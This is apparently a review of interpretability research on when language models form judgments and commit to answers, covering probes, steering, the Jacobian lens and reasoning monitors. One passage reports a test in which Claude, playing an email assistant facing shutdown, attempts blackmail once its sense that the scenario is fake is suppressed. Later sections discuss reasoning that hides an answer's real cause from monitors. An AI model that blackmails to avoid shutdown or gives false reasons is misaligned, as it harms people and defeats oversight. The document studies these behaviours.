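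They then wrote a list of 64 activities and asked Claude "Would you prefer to (A) … or (B) …?" for every pair. They used the replies to calculate an Elo score for each activity, as chess federations do for players. Being "trusted with something important" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

To see what Claude represents as it reads an activity, the researchers asked "How would you feel about …?" and measured the emotion vectors at the activity's tokens, before Claude answered. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. But Claude had already read "How would you feel about", which is a request for an evaluation.

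The steering test also puts the question first, with "Would you prefer to" before both activities. The researchers steered the model on the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% or 15% of them, respectively. Across 35 emotions, each emotion's steering effect closely followed its original correlation with preference ($r = 0.85$). Because the question comes first, this is evidence that a model evaluates an option while reading it for a choice the prompt has already introduced. This evaluation resembles the flags on list items in question-first prompts.

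### Topic or evaluation?

Task type could explain much of the preference probe's success, even if the model formed no evaluation. Models favour some kinds of task and avoid others, so a probe that only recognised coding, fiction and harmful requests would predict many of their choices.

Gilg and colleagues compared their probes with one that uses vectors from a text encoder, a model that represents what a text is about. Their probes predicted utilities better, but the encoder-based probe was competitive. It also scored benign tasks well above harmful ones, without access to the vectors of the model that made the choices.

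Their main reply is to keep the task the same and change what the model prefers. They took 500 harmful requests, wrote a benign version of each, and supplied a reply that did what the request asked. Then they compared the default assistant with a persona that a prompt had told to be evil. The table gives the average score of the harmful versions minus that of the benign ones:

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
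|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own vectors | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe reversed its ranking under the evil persona, and the encoder's did not. This is evidence against the probe being a pure topic detector, but the encoder's score also moved towards the harmful versions, and a better encoder might have reversed too. The encoder did reverse its ranking of true and false statements when a prompt told the model to lie. The readings in the table also come after a reply that had already carried out the request, so they test what the preference vector represents more than how early it appears.

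Smaller changes to the prompt also have predictable effects. Adding a line such as "you adore cheese" raised the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and on tasks that matched the added line, the shifts in score correlated at about 0.95 with the shifts in the model's choices. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it was trained only on tasks. The average scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which would mean AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores were normally distributed. This suggests that the probe measures something broader than how much the model likes a task.

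The steering results answer the objection better. The direction controlled choices even between two benign tasks. It also worked under six other personas, where the average chance of choosing the favoured task went from about 0.05 to 0.95. One of these was the evil persona, whose preferences run slightly opposite to the assistant's. A direction for "harmless topic" could make a task more attractive to the default assistant, but it should have put the evil persona off. Gilg and colleagues also point out that steering can make the model choose a task its persona would reject, which is evidence against the direction representing obedience to the persona prompt.

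The same objection applies to the emotion vectors. A high "hostile" reading on the words "defraud elderly people" may just describe the activity. Steering doesn't fully settle this, because adding "hostile" to an activity could change what Claude takes the activity to be, which would then change its preference. In a more useful test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" and changed only the number. The emotion readings just before the reply varied with the dose, even though the topic was the same and nobody had asked about emotions.

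### The Jacobian lens

A probe can detect only the evaluation its designers chose to look for. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, instead lists the words that a vector makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

A nudge to the vector at token $t$ and layer $l$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer vectors at $t$ and at later tokens. A table of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each final number changes for a small change in each original one. The researchers average these tables over token positions and 1,000 texts:

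$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{\text{final}}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(x^l) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(J_l\,x^l)\,W_U\big)$$

The second formula is the logit lens with $J_l$ inserted. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and keeps a vector's general tendency to lead to a word.

The correction can change which word gets the highest probability. Suppose a middle layer holds the vector $x^l = (0.5, 2, -1)$, and later layers typically move the second number to first place, the third to second and the first to third. Then $J_l\,x^l = (2, -1, 0.5)$. With the three-word vocabulary from the logit-lens example, and again without rescaling, the Jacobian lens gives "good" a probability of about 0.73, whereas the plain logit lens, applied to $x^l$, gives "bad" a probability of about 0.84.

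The method can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black". It shows which concepts are active but not how they relate to each other. Its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readings from later layers make no sense to a human reader.

The lens can also miss judgments that the model makes and uses. When the researchers removed the most active lens directions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment about as well as before, but its ability to reason through several unstated steps collapsed. A simple verdict such as "this review is negative" may therefore not depend on anything the lens can show.

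### Reactions while reading

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, the lens shows "ERROR" when Claude reads code with a bug that nobody has pointed out. Other readings identify a protein's function from its sequence or indicate a prompt injection.

A more elaborate version of the lens adds detail about the bug. It uses two additional trained models to find short phrases that together account for part of a vector. At the indentation before the last line of a faulty function, Claude Haiku 4.5's vectors yielded "delete keys while iterating" and the beginning of the error message that the bug would cause. When the researchers let Haiku continue from that point, it wrote the next line of code, so the phrases weren't predictions of the next token. This is a single example, and the researchers didn't test whether the reading affects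 what Haiku later writes about the code.

The evidence on users' messages is more systematic, because it compares a finished model with its *base model*, the version before post-training. In one prompt, a user reports taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and says that the pain is gone. The researchers read the word "is" in that sentence, well before the user asks for anything:

| Dose in the message | Base model | After post-training |
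|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mg (normal) | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8,000 mg (dangerous) | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

The topic can't explain this pattern, since both models read the same words and the two messages differ only in the dose. The base model's readings relate to the user's own account, while the finished model's look like an assistant's assessment of that account.

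The researchers found the same difference in three small sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentions a bereavement while asking about something practical. In ten, the user describes a hazard without noticing it, and in seven, the user asks the model to think of an item and keep it secret for now. For the first two sets, the researchers looked for words that would indicate a reaction, such as "sorry" or "danger", and for the third, they looked for the item that the model later named. In the finished model, these words typically ranked at or near the top of the lens while the model was still reading the user's message. In the base model, they usually reached the top only once the reply began, even though the two models' replies were similar.

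This fits the way post-training changes a model's incentives when it processes a user's words. In Laubrock's experiments on human and AI writing, by contrast, post-training mostly changed how a model used a text after the question. The two findings are compatible because an assistant's reply should take account of an overdose in any message, but rarely depends on whether a machine wrote a text.

The sets are small, and the researchers didn't intervene on these readings. But they showed that a model can retrieve such content from a user's message. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it noticed. They also added the lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to the tokens of that message. Claude named the implanted word in most trials. The addition had little effect on the rest of the reply, so the content stayed in the stored vectors until Claude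 reported it.

A test scenario provides stronger evidence that an unasked judgment can affect behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the executive plans to shut it down. Early in the prompt, the lens shows "fake" and "fictional", although nobody has asked whether the emails are real. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which Claude said in its reasoning that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They removed the directions at every token, including those Claude wrote itself, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the judgment Claude formed while reading from that of any it formed while reasoning.

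The lens output during reading also depends on any question that came before. In one pair of prompts, Claude read the same passage after two different questions. When asked for the next word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage. Claude used the grammatical category in both cases, but put it into a form it could report only when the question called for it. In the overdose example, Claude's evaluation appeared in the lens without a question calling for it.

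The table compares the main experiments by what the model had read when the signal appeared.

| Evaluation | Where the signal appears | What the model had read | Main result | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of an answer | Last token of the answer | The original question and the answer, but no request to judge it | AUROC 0.741, rising to 0.812 after the request | Steering shifts the verdict, with a direction fitted after the request |
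| Confidence in an answer | Line break after the answer | The question and answer, but no request for a rating | Steering works best at layers 21–25, and at layers 30–35 for the final colon | Steering, restoring, averaging and swapping the line break's vector all affect the rating |
| Preference between tasks | End of the user's message | One task, with no mention of a choice | Correlation with utility of 0.867 (Gemma) and 0.943 (Qwen) | Steering in prompts that offer a choice moves it from 0.01 to 0.99 (Gemma only) |
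| Preference between activities | Tokens of the activity | "How would you feel about", then the activity | Correlation with Elo of 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile" | Steering after "Would you prefer to" changes Elo by +212 and −303 |
| Bug in code | Inside the code | Code in which nobody has pointed out a bug | The lens shows "ERROR" | None |
| Danger of a dose | "is" in the user's message | The dose, but no request yet | "Dangerous" and "WARNING", only after post-training | None |
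| Whether a scenario is staged | Early in the prompt | Part of the scenario, with no question about whether it is real | The lens shows "fake" and "fictional" | Removing such directions at every token raises blackmail from 0 to 13 of 180 runs |

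## How early the answer is settled relative to the written reasoning

A model that has read a question may already have an answer before it writes out its reasoning, or it may reach one while writing. If it already has one, the reasoning can only confirm or overturn it. Researchers look for these early answers with probes at the last token before the reasoning. They look for answers that form later by stopping the model partway through its reasoning and making it reply.

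### Before the first word of reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on two-choice questions. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a statement about the order of objects was correct, whether an action was socially acceptable, or whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers read the vector at the final colon, when the model had seen the question and both options but had not yet written anything.

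Like Jang and colleagues, the researchers built their probe by subtracting one average vector from another. In this case, they subtracted the average for questions the model went on to answer "no" from the average for those it answered "yes". They labeled each question by the model's final answer, whether or not it was right. They also shuffled which option was A and which was B, so a probe that predicted only the letter would fail.

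| Task | AUROC before the reasoning, five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 points |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 points |
| Order of objects | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 points |

The probes did worst on the ordering task, which requires the model to combine several statements. But reasoning helped about as much on the sport task, where the probes did much better, so how well probes can decode the answer is only loosely related to how much reasoning helps.

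The probe may be detecting something simpler than a decision. A vector that represents "this sentence contains something impossible" would predict the answer to the anachronism question very well. Cox and colleagues accept this interpretation. When they applied the logit lens to the anachronism direction, the top words included general concepts such as "impossible". They argue that such a concept amounts to an answer in the context of the question, which is reasonable when the question is about that concept.

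They then steered the models by adding the direction to the vector at every token after the prompt. This flipped the answer often, and more often than adding random directions of the same length at right angles to the original. When added at high strength, even the random directions changed up to about half of the answers, as one would expect if the model could no longer process the question and was guessing between two options.

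The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers often had false premises, a conclusion that did not follow, or both. In one case, a model steered towards "plausible" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In others, the model stated correct premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. A second model classified 200 of these responses and found that 47 had only false premises, 40 had only a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 had both. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.

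Cox and colleagues treat the second kind as a sign that the answer can bypass the written reasoning. However, they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have influenced the choice directly. Steering only during the reasoning would distinguish the two explanations.

### An early answer can give way

In the same study, the researchers tested how resistant answers were to changes in the reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with "..." or with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. Removing the reasoning changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task pairs. Misleading reasoning had a larger effect, changing 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms and 10% to 38% of those about social acceptability.

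Answers to the anachronism questions could therefore be decoded almost perfectly before the reasoning was written, and the models seldom needed the reasoning to produce them. Yet bad reasoning changed these answers more often than not, so an answer that is settled early can still change. In this test the changes were errors, because the original answers were right.

The results for the ordering task are harder to interpret. With the reasoning removed, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model changed none of its 50 answers, although the probe's AUROC was only 0.690. The model may have worked out the order when the researchers forced it to answer, or it may already have had the answer at the colon in a form that the probe missed. Selecting correct answers also favours easier questions.

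Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which, unlike these models, was trained to reason at length. The probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, where the AUROC still exceeded 0.9. Steering had a negligible effect on all four tasks. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct final answers during training makes such models rely more on what they write. One model is weak evidence for this explanation, but the strong steering results can't be assumed to carry over to reasoning models.

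### One step or several

Arithmetic problems can vary in their number of steps while the subject stays the same. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo and colleagues (2024) found that models solve the single-step parts of a problem before they start writing and do more complicated multi-step calculations as they write.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, rather than which answer it would give. They read the model's vector at the last token of each question, then subtracted the average for questions it went on to get wrong from the average for those it got right. They computed the resulting direction on general trivia questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and then applied it to other subjects. For comparison, they trained classifiers on a text encoder's representation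 of the question, which contains no information about the model's own state, and asked the models to state their confidence.

The text classifier was slightly better on new trivia questions, so part of what makes a question hard for a model is visible in its wording. On other subjects, the probe usually did better. Its AUROC exceeded that of the best alternative by these margins:

| New questions | Margin over the best alternative |
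|---|---|
| Simple sums ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.28–0.39 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.10–0.22 |
| Countries of cities | 0.05–0.18 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.04–0.15 |

The exception was GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. No method predicted success well on GSM8K. The trivia direction needed only 160 training questions to perform robustly on the other subjects, but it stayed near chance on GSM8K no matter how many were used.

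Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret this as a difference between factual and arithmetic correctness, but the good results on simple sums suggest another explanation. The model can have most of what it needs for a sum or a birth year by the end of the question, while success on a word problem depends on calculations it has yet to perform. This explanation would agree with the findings of Kudo and colleagues.

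Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is weaker evidence of early commitment than predicting the answer itself. Someone can be confident of knowing the capital of Peru before the name comes to mind. The direction also seems to capture confidence, since its score correlated strongly with whether models replied "I don't know" without having been told they could.

### A worked trace

Forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning can show when its answer stops changing. Suppose a kettle costs £30, and a member gets 20% off and then another £5 off each kettle. A user asks what a member pays for two. The table gives invented answers and confidences for a model that the experimenter stops after each sentence of its reasoning.

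| Stop after | Sentence just written | Forced answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | £50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 20% of £30 is £6. | £48 | 0.30 |
| 2 | That brings one kettle down to £24. | £48 | 0.56 |
| 3 | The extra £5 off makes it £19. | £38 | 0.97 |
| 4 | Two kettles cost £38. | £38 | 0.98 |
| 5 | Wait, is the £5 off each kettle? | £38 | 0.95 |
| 6 | It is, so the answer is £38. | £38 | 0.98 |

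One way to locate the commitment is to find the last change of answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, write $A_i$ for the forced answer after sentence $i$ and define

$$t^{*} = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

Here $t^*$ is 2, because the answer changes between sentences 2 and 3 and never again. If the answer never changes, $t^*$ is −1.

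Scalena and colleagues, whose study of reasoning traces came up in the discussion of resistance, look for the largest jump in confidence instead. With $p_i$ for the confidence after sentence $i$, their *commitment boundary* is

$$i^{*} = \arg\max_{i}\,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

The largest rise in the example is 0.41, at sentence 3, so both methods give the same place. If the model briefly switched to £43 at sentence 5, the last change would move to the end of the trace, but the largest rise would stay at sentence 3. Datta and colleagues reduce this problem by smoothing, accepting a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences.

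The model had not written "38" at sentence 3, and it may have doubled the £19 only because the experimenter made it answer. Without that prompt, it might not have worked out the total until the next sentence.

### How often reasoning changes the answer

Datta and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS 20B on four kinds of task. These are the shares of cases in which the smoothed answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning at all:

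| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS 20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a fixed set | 98.8% | 96.1% |
| Multiple-choice question | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 97.3% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 23.5% | 14.6% |

Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of all queries, and when it did, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages, from which the paper's title generalises, depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The model's first and final answers usually differed on mathematics tasks but hardly ever on tool tasks.

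Two features of the measurement may make the answers look more stable than they are. The researchers counted two search queries as the same if a text encoder gave them a similarity of at least 0.9, so they could miss a change in wording that matters to a search engine. In mathematics, they recorded only the most probable first token of the answer, so a change from 420 to 49 would not register in a model that writes numbers one digit at a time. Scalena and colleagues found different answers with the same first token at a rate of about 11% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and excluded the affected traces.

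Mathematical answers usually form after the reasoning starts, but often long before it ends. *Settle* (2026) made models answer at successive points in each reasoning trace and looked for the first point from which every answer was correct. Qwen3-4B reached such a point in 87.8% of its MATH-500 traces, typically after 21% of the text. A Nemotron model reached one in 83.6% of its traces, typically after 32% of the text.

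Stopping Qwen3-4B at those points would have raised its score from 85.6% to 94.4% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and from 94.0% to 95.4% with a limit of 16,000. The gain is much smaller at the higher limit, so most of the loss at the lower one probably comes from traces that reached the right answer and then ran out of tokens. The stopping rule uses the right answer, which a real method would not have, so a real method can achieve only part of these gains.

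*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared ten stopping methods on five reasoning models and eight tasks. It found that a correct intermediate answer can become wrong after more reasoning, and that this happens more often than random variation in the model's output would explain. A model forced to stop reasoning sometimes continues inside its answer.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues studied only problems on which reasoning makes a difference. They dropped every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Their results are therefore about how models commit to an answer during reasoning, after reading the whole question. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level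 science.

This selection guarantees some rise in confidence, and every trace has a largest jump, so the finding is how large that jump is relative to the others. In GPT-OSS, it was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so a single sentence accounted for most of the rise. The jump's position depended mainly on the model. It usually came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS.

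To describe what happens on the way, the researchers set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence at the end:

$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac12\,(p_n - p_0)$$

In the kettle trace, $\tau$ is 0.54, so the £48 after sentence 2, with a confidence of 0.56, narrowly counts as a *mid-guess*, a confident answer that the model later abandons. In real traces from GPT-OSS on MATH-500, those with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). Different attempts at the same problem also tended to reach the same wrong answers along the way. In these cases, the reasoning before the boundary seems to help determine the answer, since the model takes up specific candidates and drops them.

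Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They tested this on hard mathematics problems by adding or subtracting up to 5 from randomly chosen numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning, and then forcing an answer:

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary altered | Answer unchanged, numbers after it altered |
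|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Text before the boundary clearly matters more, but altering half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers. The comparison also isn't quite even. When the researchers altered the earlier numbers, they cut the trace at the boundary, so the model had no later sentences in which to notice and repair the damage, whereas when they altered the later numbers, the model could still consult the intact earlier reasoning. The results support the weaker claim that unaltered later text usually doesn't change the answer.

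Sentences that open with "wait", "but" or "check" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't find the boundary by looking for expressions of doubt.

However, a probe can often find the boundary. Scalena and colleagues trained one on the vectors at the ends of sentences to distinguish no guess, a mid-guess and the final answer. On GPT-OSS's MATH-500 traces, it detected the final answer at the boundary or within two sentences of it in 92% of cases. Ending the reasoning as soon as the probe fired preserved 89% of the model's usual accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting until it had fired on five sentences in a row preserved 98% and saved 26%. The probe reads vectors from an undisturbed run, so the boundary isn't purely a product of forcing answers. But its training labels come from forced answers, so errors in those labels can affect what it detects.

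### Log-odds for a yes or a no

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid both probes and forced replies by calculating how probable each possible answer is at every point in the text. For a continuation $y$ made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and a text so far $\xi$, they add up the log-probabilities:

$$S(y \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

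The *finite-answer log-odds* compare the two answers:

$$\delta(\xi) = S(\text{yes} \mid \xi) - S(\text{no} \mid \xi), \qquad P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(\delta)$$

In practice, the researchers count a set of phrasings as "yes", such as a complete last line that reads "Verdict: yes", and add up their probabilities before calculating $\delta$. If the model gives the "yes" line a probability of 0.6 and the "no" line 0.06, then $\delta = \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.06 = 2.3$. Between the two permitted answers, "yes" has a probability of about 0.91. The measure ignores the remaining 0.34, which is the probability that the model writes something else next.

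By their definition, the model has committed at the first token where $\delta$ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and doesn't change sign again before the answer appears. The *lead* is the number of tokens from that point to the answer. Letting the model continue from the middle of its text and checking its answer would not measure the same thing, because a model that always picks the most probable token would reproduce its original text from any starting point, and the check would report commitment from the first word.

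Qwen3-4B had to fill in a five-line template to decide whether the sum of four numbers was even. In three versions of this task, the answer was settled with a mean lead of 17 to 20 tokens, out of 41 to 54 tokens before the answer. When the model had to say whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another, the mean lead was 31 tokens out of 37. In a stricter replication, the leads fell to 3.5 to 4.7 tokens for the even-sum task and 13.7 for the comparison.

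These leads partly reflect the template, whose fourth line is "parity = even or odd" and whose fifth gives the verdict. Once the model has written "parity = even", the verdict follows directly, but the lead is measured up to the word "yes". The median lead in the basic version was 10 tokens, roughly the length of the parity line plus the start of the last one. So in many runs, the measured commitment may coincide with the model working out that the total is even, which is when it should commit.

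A side experiment in the same paper tested a simple rule that stops as soon as $\delta$ passes 2 in either direction and has kept the same sign for three tokens. The rule nearly always stopped at the start of the response. On the even-sum task, its answer at that point matched the model's final answer 51% to 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and $\delta$ changed sign several times afterwards. On the sum-comparison task, it matched 95% of the time. A model can often tell which of two pairs has the larger sum without working out either sum exactly, whereas parity depends on the exact total. The 95% would be less impressive if one answer was much more common in that set.

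The first result also shows that a strong preference early in the response can be useless for predicting the final answer. A stable preference can also be wrong. In eight of the comparisons the model got wrong, it had settled on the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it. When Zhang and colleagues steered the model, $\delta$ moved by at most 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of about 2.6, and none of the final answers changed.

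### The word about to be written

In November 2026, Han and colleagues objected to treating a successful answer probe as evidence that a model has made a decision. Just before a model writes "carbon dioxide", its vectors must contain whatever is needed to produce those words. A probe that finds "carbon dioxide" at that point may have detected only the upcoming words, and the model may be about to reject carbon dioxide as the answer.

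They used puzzles in which the model follows a chain of rules to pick one of several candidates. The candidates all play the same role in the puzzle, so superficial features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of the puzzles. A probe tried to read the final answer at various distances from the place where the model first wrote it in the conclusion:

| Position | Final answer read correctly |
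|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18.2% (chance level) |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

This probe's accuracy falls by more than half as soon as the model has written the answer. That should not happen if the probe tracked a settled decision. It seems instead to detect the word the model is about to write.

The *two-target test* makes the comparison directly. Reasoning often mentions wrong candidates before it reaches the right one. At the token just before the first such mention, Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another of the same design to predict the final answer. They subtracted the accuracy expected by chance from each and took the difference:

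$$\Delta = (\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - c_{\text{next}}) - (\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - c_{\text{final}})$$

In Qwen3.5-4B, probe accuracy was 0.966 for the next mention (chance 0.234) and 0.221 for the final answer (chance 0.186), so $\Delta$ was about 0.70. In Llama-3.1-8B, $\Delta$ was 0.575. Chance is slightly higher for the next mention because a probe that has learned only to avoid the right answer has fewer candidates left.

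To check whether the probe was bad at detecting final answers, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the vectors. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy in Qwen rose from 0.221 to 0.317. The probe was therefore sensitive to a signal of that form, although the model could represent its answer in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

The paper also contains a counterexample. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions with its reasoning mode on, and this time the probe pooled information from all the text so far. Where the next option letter differed from the final answer, the probe's accuracy exceeded its baseline by 0.63 for the final answer but only 0.23 for the next letter. Even before the model had referred to any option, accuracy for the final answer was 0.40 above the baseline. On questions the model got wrong, the probe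 predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice.

The two experiments differ in model, task, probe and position, and an attempt to separate these factors failed because some of the probes did not train properly. The type of task may plausibly explain the different results, but nobody has tested this. The puzzles required the model to work through the rules, and a probe at the end of the prompt could not detect the answer. For many exam questions, the other model could have recalled the answer, or recognised it among the options, before it started writing.

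The objection has a different force for each of the earlier results:

- Cox and colleagues read the vector before the reasoning starts, usually many tokens before the answer, so their probe results are largely safe. Their steering is more exposed, because it also acted on the answer's own tokens.
- Boppana and colleagues decoded final answers early in the reasoning on easy multiple-choice questions. The letter of the answer seldom appears before the conclusion in such traces, and the counterexample, which uses their kind of probe, supports them. Han and colleagues accept that both sets of findings can hold.
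- The commitment boundary rests on forced answers, so a probe's confusion can't have produced it. The probes that detect the boundary could still be picking up an answer that the model is about to write at that very point.
- The logit lens is the most exposed, because it reads the next word by design. Deleting the direction of the answer's token, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* did, can't settle the matter, because the model needs that direction to write the word.
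- In the parity template, the word "even" settles the verdict, so some of the measured lead may come from the model being about to write that word.

Han and colleagues also swapped whole vectors between two points in the same puzzle, each just before the model mentioned a different candidate. The next candidate mentioned changed to match the new vector in 70% of cases, but the final answer changed in only 0.5%. The researchers call this test exploratory, and the 70% figure is unsurprising because a vector taken just before a word would be expected to contain information about that word. Still, the test shows that the candidate a model is about to mention can often be changed without changing its conclusion.

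### Recall, easy questions and multi-step problems

A simple check on all of this is how well models do with no reasoning at all. If a model can't produce the right answer directly, it probably didn't have that answer in a usable form before it began to write. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report accuracy with and without reasoning on 25 tasks. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

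| Task | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 66% |
| School mathematics in words (GSM8K) | 9% | 85% |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 16% | 45% |
| Chains of truth-tellers and liars | 51% | 92% |
| General-knowledge questions with hidden steps | 64% | 75% |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 74% | 79% |
| Film recommendations | 63% | 53% |

The liar puzzles have two possible answers, so 51% is no better than guessing. In the first four rows, then, the model mostly needed written reasoning to reach the right answer. On sport, it was right almost as often without any written reasoning, which fits the strong probe results that Cox and colleagues found on a similar task. Reasoning made the film recommendations worse, so it must sometimes have led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

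Another experiment in the paper seems at first to contradict this, because it might suggest that the model already had the answers before it wrote anything. The researchers asked Llama for a direct answer and rotated a single vector at the last token of the prompt. This raised its average accuracy over the 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned, and it wrote only 19 tokens on average.

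However, the direction of the rotation came from the written reasoning, so the rotation supplies information that the model obtained by reasoning. For each question, the researchers let the model reason at length, then copied the vectors from that text, one at a time, into the direct prompt. They used an answer key to sort the vectors by whether the copy led to the right answer, and built the direction mainly from the successful ones. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, so the benefit came from something specific to each question. Even after the rotation, the model wrote out short intermediate steps when the answer required calculation.

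The different methods agree reasonably well when each type of task is considered separately. For recall, recognition and simple judgments, the model often has an answer before it writes any reasoning, though misleading reasoning can still change it. For problems that need several dependent steps, the answer usually forms during the reasoning, often well before the reasoning ends.

Researchers disagree about how much difficulty matters within the second group. Boppana and colleagues found that models keep writing after they have reached an answer mainly on easier questions, while Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. Differences in their samples may explain much of the disagreement, because Scalena and colleagues had removed every question the model could answer without reasoning, which eliminated most of the contrast between easy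 and hard questions.

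## What early commitment means for monitoring written reasoning

In *monitoring*, a person or a second model reads a model's reasoning to check on it. This is harder when the model's answer forms well before the reasoning ends. A monitor that sees a model weigh four options and choose one will normally assume that the weighing produced the choice. If it did, a mistake or a bad motive behind the choice should show up in the text.

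Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called monitoring written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its *Technical primer* (2026), defines *monitorability* more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. By that definition, reasoning that misrepresents when a decision was made can still be useful if it gives the right reasons.

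### Late reasons and false reasons

Suppose a model has settled on "no" before it starts to explain whether the kettle would suit an office. It then writes that the handle came loose in the second week, that an office kettle gets heavy use, and that the office should choose a different one. If the loose handle led to the "no", the explanation is true even though the model wrote it after settling on the answer.

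Suppose the prompt also mentioned that the user's manager dislikes the brand, and that this remark produced the "no". The same explanation would then misstate the reason for the answer, but a monitor would see no difference in the text, and the model could have decided at the same point in both cases. A model could also give a false reason without deciding early. It could change its answer halfway through because of the manager and still cite the handle.

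Early commitment therefore doesn't imply that the stated reasons are false. To test the reasons, an experimenter has to know what caused the answer. Cox and colleagues knew this because they had steered the models towards a wrong answer, and they found false premises in the models' reasoning. Most of the newer evidence is about when models commit to an answer.

### Easy recall and hard questions

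Boppana and colleagues measured how far a model's text lags behind its answer. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). Both models read each question and its four options before they began to reason. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,280 exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that often take several steps.

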